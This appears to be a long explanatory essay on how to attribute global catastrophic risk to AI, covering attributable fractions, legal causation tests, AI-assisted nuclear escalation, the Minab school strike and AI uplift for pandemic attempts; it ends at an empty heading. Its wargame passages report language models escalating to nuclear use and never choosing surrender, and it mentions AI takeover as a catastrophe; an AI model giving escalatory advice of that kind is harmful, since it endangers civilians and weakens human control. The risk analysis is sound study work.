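In the 1995 Daubert case (*43 F.3d 1311*), a US federal appeals court considered whether Bendectin, a drug taken during pregnancy, had caused limb defects in children. About one child in a thousand is born with such a defect anyway. The court therefore wanted evidence that the rate was more than two per thousand among children whose mothers took the drug, and none of the families' epidemiologists claimed it was that high. The judges acknowledged that their rule would produce unjust results, because if a drug increases a risk without doubling it, some of the people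 it injured will receive nothing. But if everyone who might have been affected could claim, most of the money would go to people the drug had not injured.

Tian and Pearl consider the rule conservative. Without confounding, the attributable fraction is the lowest value the probability of necessity can take, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half.

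Lord Phillips was more sceptical in the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that almost always results from breathing asbestos. Asbestos at the factory where she worked had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 in a million, an attributable fraction of about 15%. The trial judge rejected her family's claim because the risk had not doubled. Lord Phillips thought that scientists understood too little about how the disease develops for courts to settle its cause from such figures. More generally, he called a relative risk just over 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding, since the margin is so fine and the data may be unreliable. He also saw no place for the doubling test when two agents act together to cause a disease, as AI advice and nuclear weapons do in the war case. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological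 Evidence*, note that the court's discussion of the test was not binding.

Lord Phillips repeated an American judge's example about a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. A taxi of unknown colour knocks someone down. Based only on the number of taxis, we would estimate a 75% chance that it was blue, but that estimate uses no evidence from this particular accident. A dent in one of the blue taxis would be much better evidence.

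### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. AI exists in all of them, and 100 contain a catastrophe. The table shows which of the listed causes were necessary for each catastrophe.

| Causes needed | Futures |
|---|---|
| AI only | 20 |
| AI and an engineered pathogen | 30 |
| An engineered pathogen only | 10 |
| AI and nuclear weapons | 20 |
| Nuclear weapons only | 15 |
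| Something else | 5 |
| Total | 100 |

An AI takeover could belong in the top row. Where a row names two causes, removing either of them would prevent the catastrophe.

Without AI, 70 of the catastrophes (20 + 30 + 20) would not happen, and the risk would fall from 10% to 3%. AI therefore has an excess risk of 7 percentage points, a relative risk of about 3.3 and an attributable fraction of 70%. Removing engineered pathogens would prevent 40 catastrophes, removing nuclear weapons would prevent 35, and removing the remaining causes would prevent 5.

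If four research teams each studied one of these causes, they would report risks of 7%, 4%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Every team would be right, but their estimates would add up to 15%, while the total risk is 10%. The sum is five percentage points too high because two teams count each of the 50 futures with two causes.

Evidence about a particular catastrophe changes the probability that AI was necessary, much as the dent does in the taxi example. If investigators find an engineered pathogen, the catastrophe is one of the 40 caused by such pathogens, 30 of which needed AI, so the probability rises from 70% to 75%. If the catastrophe was a nuclear war, the probability falls to 20 out of 35, or about 57%.

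Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that introducing a cause would bring about the event when neither was already present. Without AI, 970 of the 1,000 futures would contain no catastrophe, and adding AI would cause a catastrophe in 70 of those, or about 7%. Someone investigating a catastrophe would want to know the 70% probability that AI was necessary for it, while someone deciding whether to introduce AI would care more about the 7% probability that it would cause a catastrophe in an otherwise safe future.

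### Component causes and sums above 100%

The four attributable fractions are 70%, 40%, 35% and 5%, which add up to 150%. Such fractions can correctly total more than 100%, as Rothman and Greenland (2005) show in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. In their model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Removing any one component prevents the outcome, so a single case can count towards the fraction for every component.

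The main example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who neither smoke nor drink, there is one case per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had not drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. On the simplest reading, six of the twelve cases needed both smoking and alcohol and therefore count in both percentages.

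A case can have any number of component causes, so the sum has no upper limit. Adding computer chips to the list in the worked example would raise the sum by at least another 70 percentage points, because all the futures that needed AI also needed chips.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate about whether it is acceptable for attributable fractions to add up to more than 100%. Rowe, Powell and Flanders argued in 2004 that it is, because several risk factors can contribute to the same case. Their argument is arithmetically sound, since the total would be an error only if someone presented the fractions as shares of one whole.

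Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which critics made this error. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40% to explain. Whether or not the 40% was right, the critics assumed that each cancer has only one cause. Someone who reasoned the same way about the worked example would see that pathogens and nuclear weapons account for 75% and wrongly conclude that AI accounts for at most 25%.

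Fractions can also add up to less than 100%. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains that measures of excess risk understate a cause's effect when another sufficient cause was present anyway. Suppose that AI and the pathogen would each have been enough to cause the catastrophe in the 30 futures they share (overdetermination). Removing only one of them would prevent none of those 30 catastrophes, so AI's count would fall to 40 and the pathogen's to 10, and the four counts would add up to only 90.

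Even perfect statistics might not show which kind of overlap is present. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a group of two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill, and both together make everyone ill. The numbers would be the same if one person reacted only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. To fill in a table like the one above, forecasters need to explain how AI and the other causes work together, as well as estimate how often catastrophes happen.

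### How health statistics handle the overlap

Statisticians assign each death one underlying cause, usually the disease or injury that started the chain of events, so deaths by disease add up to the total. Deaths by risk factor overlap, because the same death can be attributed to both smoking and high blood pressure. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares health across countries, publishes both kinds of figure.

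*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats the overlap between risk factors as an opportunity, because the overlap gives health services several ways to prevent the same illness.

*Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) describes a famous 1981 table by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto. They attributed 30% of American cancer deaths to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller shares to other factors, and their best estimates added up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that one cancer could have several causes and wrote that they hoped nobody would add the figures, but many readers did. When Peto published a new version in 1985, the percentages had hardly changed, but he gave the total as "200 or more". He explained that the known figures came to about 100 only by coincidence, and that the total would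 grow as scientists learned more. A list of estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics that adds up to about 100% may likewise leave out causes that nobody has studied yet.

Krieger also quotes a warning from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose that causes become harder to detect as they become more common. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate the people who got it from those who didn't. If every nuclear power relied on AI advice, comparing crises that led to war with crises that didn't would reveal little about AI's role. Researchers would have to compare these crises with ones from before the technology spread, and much else would have changed since then.

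### Ways to make the shares add up

A forecaster who wants a breakdown that adds up to 100% can choose a rule for the shared cases. One rule is to label each catastrophe by the weapon that killed people, as statisticians might label a death by the disease. Another is to attribute every shared case to AI. A compromise is to split each shared case equally among its causes.

| Method | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons | Something else | Sum |
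|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for counts | 70 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 150 |
| Label by weapon | 20 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 100 |
| Label shared cases as AI | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Equal division | 45 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 100 |

AI's share of the total ranges from 20% to 70% here, although nothing about the futures has changed.

Equal division gives the Shapley value in this example. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the gains when people cooperate. To calculate it, imagine removing the causes one at a time, and credit each with the catastrophes that its removal prevents at that point. If AI goes first, it gets credit for 70. If pathogens have already gone, removing AI prevents only 40 more, and if nuclear weapons have already gone, it prevents 50 more. If both have gone, only 20 remain for AI to prevent. There are six possible orders for these three causes.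 AI comes before both weapons in two of them and after both in another two, so its average is

(70 + 70 + 40 + 50 + 20 + 20) / 6 = 45.

Labelling shared cases as AI gives the same result as removing AI first in this calculation, and labelling them by weapon gives the same result as removing it last.

Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total according to one causal sequence instead of averaging over all possible sequences. This works best when the sequence is clear. In the war case, states built nuclear weapons decades before they had AI advisers, but the AI's advice came before anyone used the weapons, so either cause could reasonably be placed first.

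Dividing a risk equally among its causes does not measure how much each one contributed, even if it seems fair. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears only in certain strains of fowl and only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will call the trait genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies its feed will blame the corn. Both genes and corn are necessary, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to assign each a portion of the causation. Fuchs and Berger (2004) make a related argument in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, that neither ordinary nor average attributable fractions represent the proportion of cases that each exposure caused.

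The answer also depends on which causes the forecaster lists. Suppose the 30 pandemics involving AI also needed a third condition, such as a government's failure to stockpile protective equipment. If the forecaster lists that failure too, equal division gives AI 10 of those cases instead of 15, and its total falls from 45 to 40, even though its role in events is the same.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead gives a weight to each class of causal combination, so that the weights add up to 100%. For catastrophes, this would mean publishing the six rows of the original table, from which readers could calculate any of the other breakdowns. Forecasters would have to estimate more quantities, but the usual single figure for each cause already depends on an unstated decision about how to count the shared cases.

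### Catastrophes that AI prevents

Suppose that AI in the example also acts as a security factor and averts a catastrophe in 20 other futures. Removing AI would still prevent 70 catastrophes, but it would also allow 20 new ones. The number of catastrophes would fall from 100 to 50, so the risk would fall from 10% to 5% rather than to 3%.

AI's net excess risk is now 5 percentage points, its relative risk is 2 and its attributable fraction is 50%. Its gross effect is unchanged. AI is still necessary for 70 of the 100 catastrophes that occur, so the probability of necessity is still 70%. Because AI now also prevents some catastrophes, the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on that probability. Given only the two total risks, Tian and Pearl's bounds would put the probability of necessity between 50% and 100%. A court that required the risk to more than double would reject a claim that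 AI caused the catastrophe, even though AI was necessary in 70% of cases.

If AI prevented catastrophes in 80 other futures, removing it would raise the risk from 10% to 11%. The attributable fraction would be negative, even though AI would still be a but-for cause of 70% of the catastrophes that happened. The AI warning systems that prevent two nuclear wars and start one are an example.

The difference between net and gross effects also matters for policy. With 20 averted catastrophes, abolishing AI would reduce the risk to 5%, while safeguards that stopped all of AI's harmful contributions and kept its benefits would reduce it to 3%. Forecasters who report only the net effect leave out two percentage points of the reduction such safeguards could achieve.

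### Other reasons why separate estimates add up to too much

Adding risks can also go wrong when no catastrophe has more than one cause. Two different catastrophes might happen in the same period, and a simple sum would count that future twice. For two independent risks r₁ and r₂, Ord gives the rule

total risk = r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂.

Risks of 10% and 5% therefore combine to 14.5%, not 15%. The difference is small unless the risks are large. Removing one risk also helps less when another is high. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total by 9.5 percentage points if the other risk is 5%, but by only 2 points if the other risk is 80%, because the other catastrophe would probably happen anyway.

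This rule cannot correct double counting. In the worked example, each of the 100 futures contains at most one catastrophe. Applying the rule to the four estimates of 7%, 4%, 3.5% and 0.5% gives about 14.3%, still far above the true 10%. The risks are not independent, because the same pandemic or war is counted in two of the estimates.

Epidemiologists use a similar formula to combine the effects of several risk factors. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* calculates a joint fraction as one minus the product of (1 − fraction) for each factor, because adding the fractions would overestimate the effect. For AI and pathogens, this gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82%. The true figure is 80%, since removing both would leave 20 of the 100 catastrophes. The estimate is close only because the overlap happens to be near what independent factors would produce.

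People also tend to give the parts of a category more total probability than the whole. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment about causes of death in the United States. Participants who judged the probability of death from natural causes gave 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%, even though these categories do not overlap. Naming the parts seems to bring more possibilities to mind.

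A forecaster who gives separate probabilities for takeover, AI-assisted pandemics and AI-assisted war may end up with a higher total than one who answers a single question about AI. So when separate forecasts add up to more than the forecasters' own total, double counting is only one possible explanation. Asking the same forecasters for the probability of each combination of causes would help show how much of the excess comes from overlap.

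### Choosing a measure for each purpose

People often read the attributable fraction as the share of harm that would disappear without its cause. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) argues that this reading is meaningless unless some intervention could remove the harm without changing anything else. For example, an estimate of deaths from obesity does not show how many lives a policy would save, because better diets and widespread liposuction would have very different effects. Similarly, a treaty that slowed AI development and a military attack on data centres might both reduce the use of AI, but the attack could start a war.

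Levine adds that a broadly defined risk factor can account for a large fraction of cases without adding any new understanding. For example, being over 15 would count as a "risk factor" for nearly 100% of breast cancer. Similarly, forecasters who count every program that learns from data as AI will attribute more catastrophes to AI than those who count only the most advanced models.

The relevant measure for choosing between two policies is the excess risk of one over the other, taking into account any catastrophes that AI would prevent. Investigators of a past catastrophe should use the probability of necessity, which is the probability that it would not have happened without a given cause, updated with evidence about that event. Equal division is more suitable for sharing a bill, for instance if several industries had to pay into a compensation fund and agreed that a fair rule mattered more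 than a causal one. A forecaster describing the overall danger should publish the risk from each combination of causes.

The shares are a poor guide to dividing the government's budget, because the value of each programme depends on what else the government funds. In the original example, a perfect defence against pathogens would prevent 40 catastrophes and perfect AI safeguards would prevent 70. Together they would prevent 80, not 110, because both would stop the same 30 pandemics. Once the defence against pathogens is in place, the safeguards would prevent only 40 more catastrophes. They might still be the better purchase if they cost less or are more likely to work.

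All these calculations give every catastrophe the same weight. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* calls this reasonable for comparing existential risks, since their outcomes usually differ much less in severity than in probability. It is less reasonable for global catastrophes, because one may kill a tenth of humanity and another nearly everyone. If the AI-only catastrophes in the example were takeovers that left no survivors, and the nuclear wars killed one person in five, a government that wanted to save as many lives as possible would have to weight each future by its number of deaths before calculating AI's contribution.

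## When AI helps to escalate a war

A nuclear war requires nuclear weapons, so AI would never be the only cause of one. AI could still make a great-power war more likely or deadlier in at least five ways. A person usually makes the last decision in each, but for different reasons.

| How AI contributes | Who decides last | Comparison world |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty warning or analysis | A leader who believes it | Human analysts or older software interpret the same data |
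| Less time to decide | A leader in a hurry, or software that responds without approval | The same systems, with time reserved for human checks |
| Advice that favours escalation | A leader who accepts it | Human advisers in the same crisis |
| Threats to the survival of nuclear forces | A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate | Submarines and mobile missiles stay hard to find |
| Rivalry over AI | A leader who attacks before a rival pulls ahead | The same rivalry, but nobody expects AI to decide it |

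### Warnings, time and fear

Warning systems produced false alarms before AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI therefore adds to this risk only if it produces more false alarms than the people and software it replaces, or if officers catch a smaller share of them. Officers could catch a smaller share even if the system is nearly always right, because they would get little practice in doubting it.

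It is harder for one government to control how quickly it must act, because that depends partly on its adversaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Two governments that prefer slow, careful procedures could each automate because it expects the other to. Faster targeting can also make a war deadlier, since a military that picks targets in minutes can strike more of them before anyone reconsiders.

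Leaders may escalate a war because they suspect that an enemy's AI can track their submarines and missiles, even if it can't. The enemy may have no convincing way to prove that its software is less capable than they fear.

A government could also launch a preventive attack because of what it believes about AI. Suppose it thinks that the first state to build the most advanced AI will permanently dominate all the others. If it is falling behind, it may bomb its rival's data centres while it still can, and the rival may retaliate. Even if the government was wrong about what AI would have done for its rival, the war would still depend on a belief about AI, although no AI system had done anything harmful.

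### Wargames with language models

Researchers have studied escalatory advice more directly than the other routes. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which language models acted for invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use. The same paper describes a wargame about the United States and China in which Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

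In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

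In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

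Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The result is still worrying for anyone who tests a model only in unhurried conditions and then uses it in a crisis.

The games also provide evidence about preventive attacks. In every game about a shift in power between the two states, models produced arguments for acting before the balance changed. But at least one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which weakens the evidence. The two states were also rivals over territory and status rather than AI.

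Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.

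The advice was also inconsistent. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A commander who was advised to threaten nuclear war might have received different advice by asking again. To find out what a model would have recommended under slightly different conditions, investigators would therefore have to run it many times, and might get only a probability.

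Nuclear use occurred in 95% of games but under 2% of answers partly because one study counted whole games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Deadlines, hostile opponents and the aim of winning may account for the rest of the difference. A small chance of terrible advice each time leaders ask can therefore add up to a large chance over a long crisis.

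Neither study shows whether AI advice makes war more likely than human advice does, because neither had people face the same decisions. Let r_AI be the chance that an AI adviser recommends nuclear use in a crisis, and r_human the chance that the human adviser it replaces would do so. Let d be how much such a recommendation raises the chance that the leader gives the order. If leaders treat both advisers alike,

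change in risk = (r_AI − r_human) × d.

If r_AI is 2%, r_human is 1% and d is 50%, AI advice adds half a percentage point of risk per crisis. If r_human is 3% instead, it lowers the risk by half a point. The wargames provide estimates only of r_AI, and the models in them lacked the instructions, documents and tools that a military would add.

Human players would only partly fill the gap, since nobody dies in a game. Payne suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models lack it. He also points out that we have only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, so the human taboo against using them may be more fragile than it looks. The value of d is uncertain too. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these statements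 don't show how often those people would reject a machine's advice.

### The school in Minab

No known nuclear crisis has depended on AI advice, but a conventional strike in 2026 shows how hard it is to establish what such advice contributed. On 28 February, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

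Suspicion quickly fell on AI. The Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and uses Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

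Officials told The New York Times in March that the deadly strike on a school in Iran was probably caused by human error, not new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave more detail, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound had probably been on a target list people had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have revealed the school, but analysts missed these signs or failed to update the database. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike.

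Later reports described people overlooking warnings. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites reporting that one analyst had questioned the site's assessment as early as 2019, and that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored alerts in the targeting platform to recheck old intelligence.

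In October, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the mislabelled site as a target for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

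Despite the headlines, the accounts agree that the record was wrong before Maven used it, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. The outdated record was almost certainly a but-for cause, since military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Whether Maven was also a but-for cause depends on what would have happened without it. If the older process would have sent the same list to the same reviewers, the missiles would probably have hit the school anyway. If slower work would have given those reviewers time to act on the alerts, Maven's speed was a but-for cause, even if the software worked as intended.

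Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and some of them may have reasons to prefer one account. Blaming analysts protects an expensive AI programme, while blaming excessive trust in AI may take some responsibility off whoever ignored the alerts. Human Rights Watch (2026) did not settle which account is right, but argued that the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions, so the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", whichever tool the staff used.

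Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could be sensible even if Maven contributed to the deaths, because software that compares new satellite images with old ones might catch another outdated record.

### Did railway timetables cause the First World War?

Researchers often divide the risks from AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Neither word fits Bloomberg's account of Minab very well, because the software processed the data it had and its users thought they were attacking a military base. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both words focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, and so on fixing one system or deterring one person. They propose also asking how a technology changes the situation in which people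 make decisions. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system in 1914 as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a huge war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered.

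The timetables clearly affected some decisions. In late July Tsar Nicholas II tried to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a full one later, and on 30 July he ordered full mobilisation. Two days later the German emperor, briefly hoping that Britain and France would stay out, wanted to send his whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that he could not improvise a new deployment for so many men. The existing plan sent most of them west through Belgium, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

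But Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia on 28 July, with a promise of German support, and no timetable forced either government to take that risk. The year before, German planners had also stopped updating an alternative plan for a large deployment in the east, so the army's rigidity came from their choices as well as from the railways. With the same railways but more flexible plans, the war might have spread more slowly or to fewer countries. Timetables therefore probably affected the war's speed and extent more than the decision to fight.

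The comparison supports a modest version of the structural argument: a technology can make a war larger or harder to stop without malfunctioning and without being the reason anyone wanted to fight. It also suggests that AI's effect is better measured against a world where militaries keep their AI systems but change the plans built around them than against a world without AI. They can, for example, require an officer to approve each cyber response. A state may be reluctant to slow its own responses while its rivals stay fast, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasise agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which rivals accepted limits together.

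### The war case under the two tests

In the invented war case, the AI system's recommendation is a but-for cause if the president would otherwise have waited, and the president's order probably does not break the chain of proximate cause. The automated cyber exchange is also a but-for cause if the president would have waited with the warning network intact. If the damaged network alone would have provoked the launch, the exchange is a but-for cause and the recommendation is not. In that case, investigators could find that the model's advice did not cause the war and still conclude that AI did.

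Without the bad advice, the two tests give different results. Suppose the first state moves its launchers because it fears that the enemy's AI can find its submarines. Human analysts on the other side mistake the move for preparation to attack, and their president orders a strike. AI is still a but-for cause if the launchers would otherwise have stayed in their bases. It is much harder to call AI a proximate cause, because the tracking software made no mistake and advised nobody. A forecaster should include this war in the risk from AI, although a court would probably find no AI developer liable for it.

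The tests diverge even further in the case of a preventive attack on data centres. If the government would not have attacked without the race to build advanced AI, that race is a but-for cause. But the leaders who order the bombing act deliberately and for their own purposes, and that kind of act is the most likely to break the chain of causation. Forecasters who exclude every war that people choose to start will leave out the wars most obviously fought over AI.

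### Arsenals, politics and the wars AI might prevent

All these versions require nuclear weapons and political decisions, which many people would call the main cause. There is good evidence that the danger was rising for reasons other than AI. Jensen and colleagues note that states are modernising their arsenals while arms control is breaking down. They also cite a 2023 warning from the UN's disarmament chief that nuclear weapons were more likely to be used than at any time since the Cold War. Reducing arsenals would also limit the damage from a war however it began, which better AI advice could not do.

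Nuclear weapons explain why a war could kill a billion people, which is a strong argument for arms control. But if militaries automated their warning systems while the arsenals and political disputes stayed the same, the weapons would not explain why the chance of war had changed. An estimate of AI's excess risk concerns that change, so it can be large even if AI is a minor part of the full explanation of the war.

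AI could also reduce the risk of escalation. It might catch false alarms, and software that finds mobile missiles for an attack could also count them to verify a treaty. Governments that can check each other's promises have less reason to assume the worst.

Better warning can still increase the risk of war if leaders spend less time checking alarms. Suppose a country has ten serious false alarms in a decade, and each has a 1% chance of causing a war because nobody corrects it in time. The expected number of wars is 0.1. An AI system then halves the false alarms to five. If leaders trust it enough to allow less time for checking, and the chance per alarm rises to 4%, the expected number of wars doubles to 0.2. If they instead use the time the system saves for more checking, and the chance falls to 0.5%, the expected number drops to 0.025.

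## When AI helps someone start a pandemic

Researchers can test how much AI helps people with laboratory work in biology. They give some people an AI model and the internet, give others only the internet, and set both groups the same harmless laboratory task. The difference in the groups' success is the uplift from AI. Researchers can't run a similar test for a nuclear crisis, because they can't put world leaders through the same crisis twice, once with AI advisers and once with human ones.

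### From uplift to the probability of a pandemic

Success at a laboratory task is only one link in the chain that leads to a pandemic. A simple model multiplies four links:

pandemics per year = attempts per year × success per attempt × chance of spread × chance that the response fails.

Suppose that groups like the one in the pandemic case make a serious attempt once every 50 years, and that 10% succeed, meaning that they make and release a pathogen. Suppose also that one release in five spreads widely, and that health services fail to contain a quarter of those. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.01% a year. If AI raises the success rate to 40%, the risk rises to 0.04%. If twice as many groups also try because the work is easier, it reaches 0.08%. If AI-designed vaccines then halve the chance that health services fail to contain the spread, it returns to 0.04%.

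| Link | How AI could change it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More people believe they could succeed | Past cases and expert judgment |
| Success per attempt | Better plans, fewer mistakes | Controlled trials of some steps |
| Spread | Choice or design of the pathogen | Expert judgment |
| Response | Faster vaccines, or less public trust | No uplift trial covers it |

Counting attempts is difficult even for a company that can read its users' conversations. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used its chatbot for worrying biological research. This count leaves out anyone who used another model or went unnoticed, and it may include people who meant no harm.

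*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses past cases, interviews and a survey to estimate every step in the chain for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti assumes that AI would let another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. The number of people able to make such a virus then rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try than trained biologists.

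On these figures, the attributable fraction (the excess risk divided by the risk with AI) is 85%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, but imply nearly the same fraction. The absolute risk is much less certain. Righetti's 90% range for the world with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year.

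His central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range up to 10 million. A global catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, so his figures can't be used directly as the probability of the invented pandemic.

### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus.

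Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial favoured AI. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

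A relative risk of 1.4 corresponds to an attributable fraction of about 30%, and one of 2.62 to about 62%. At the bottom of the range, AI would have made success less likely. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether most novices who succeeded with AI would have failed without it, even at the one step it studied.

*Measuring skill-based uplift* reports a smaller pilot of similar design at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. With so few participants, the pilot could detect only a very large effect.

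AI helps novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the tasks that required programming. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on some sets they beat experts. The study measured knowledge and analysis, though, and a person who can answer a question about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out.

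### What developers say about their models

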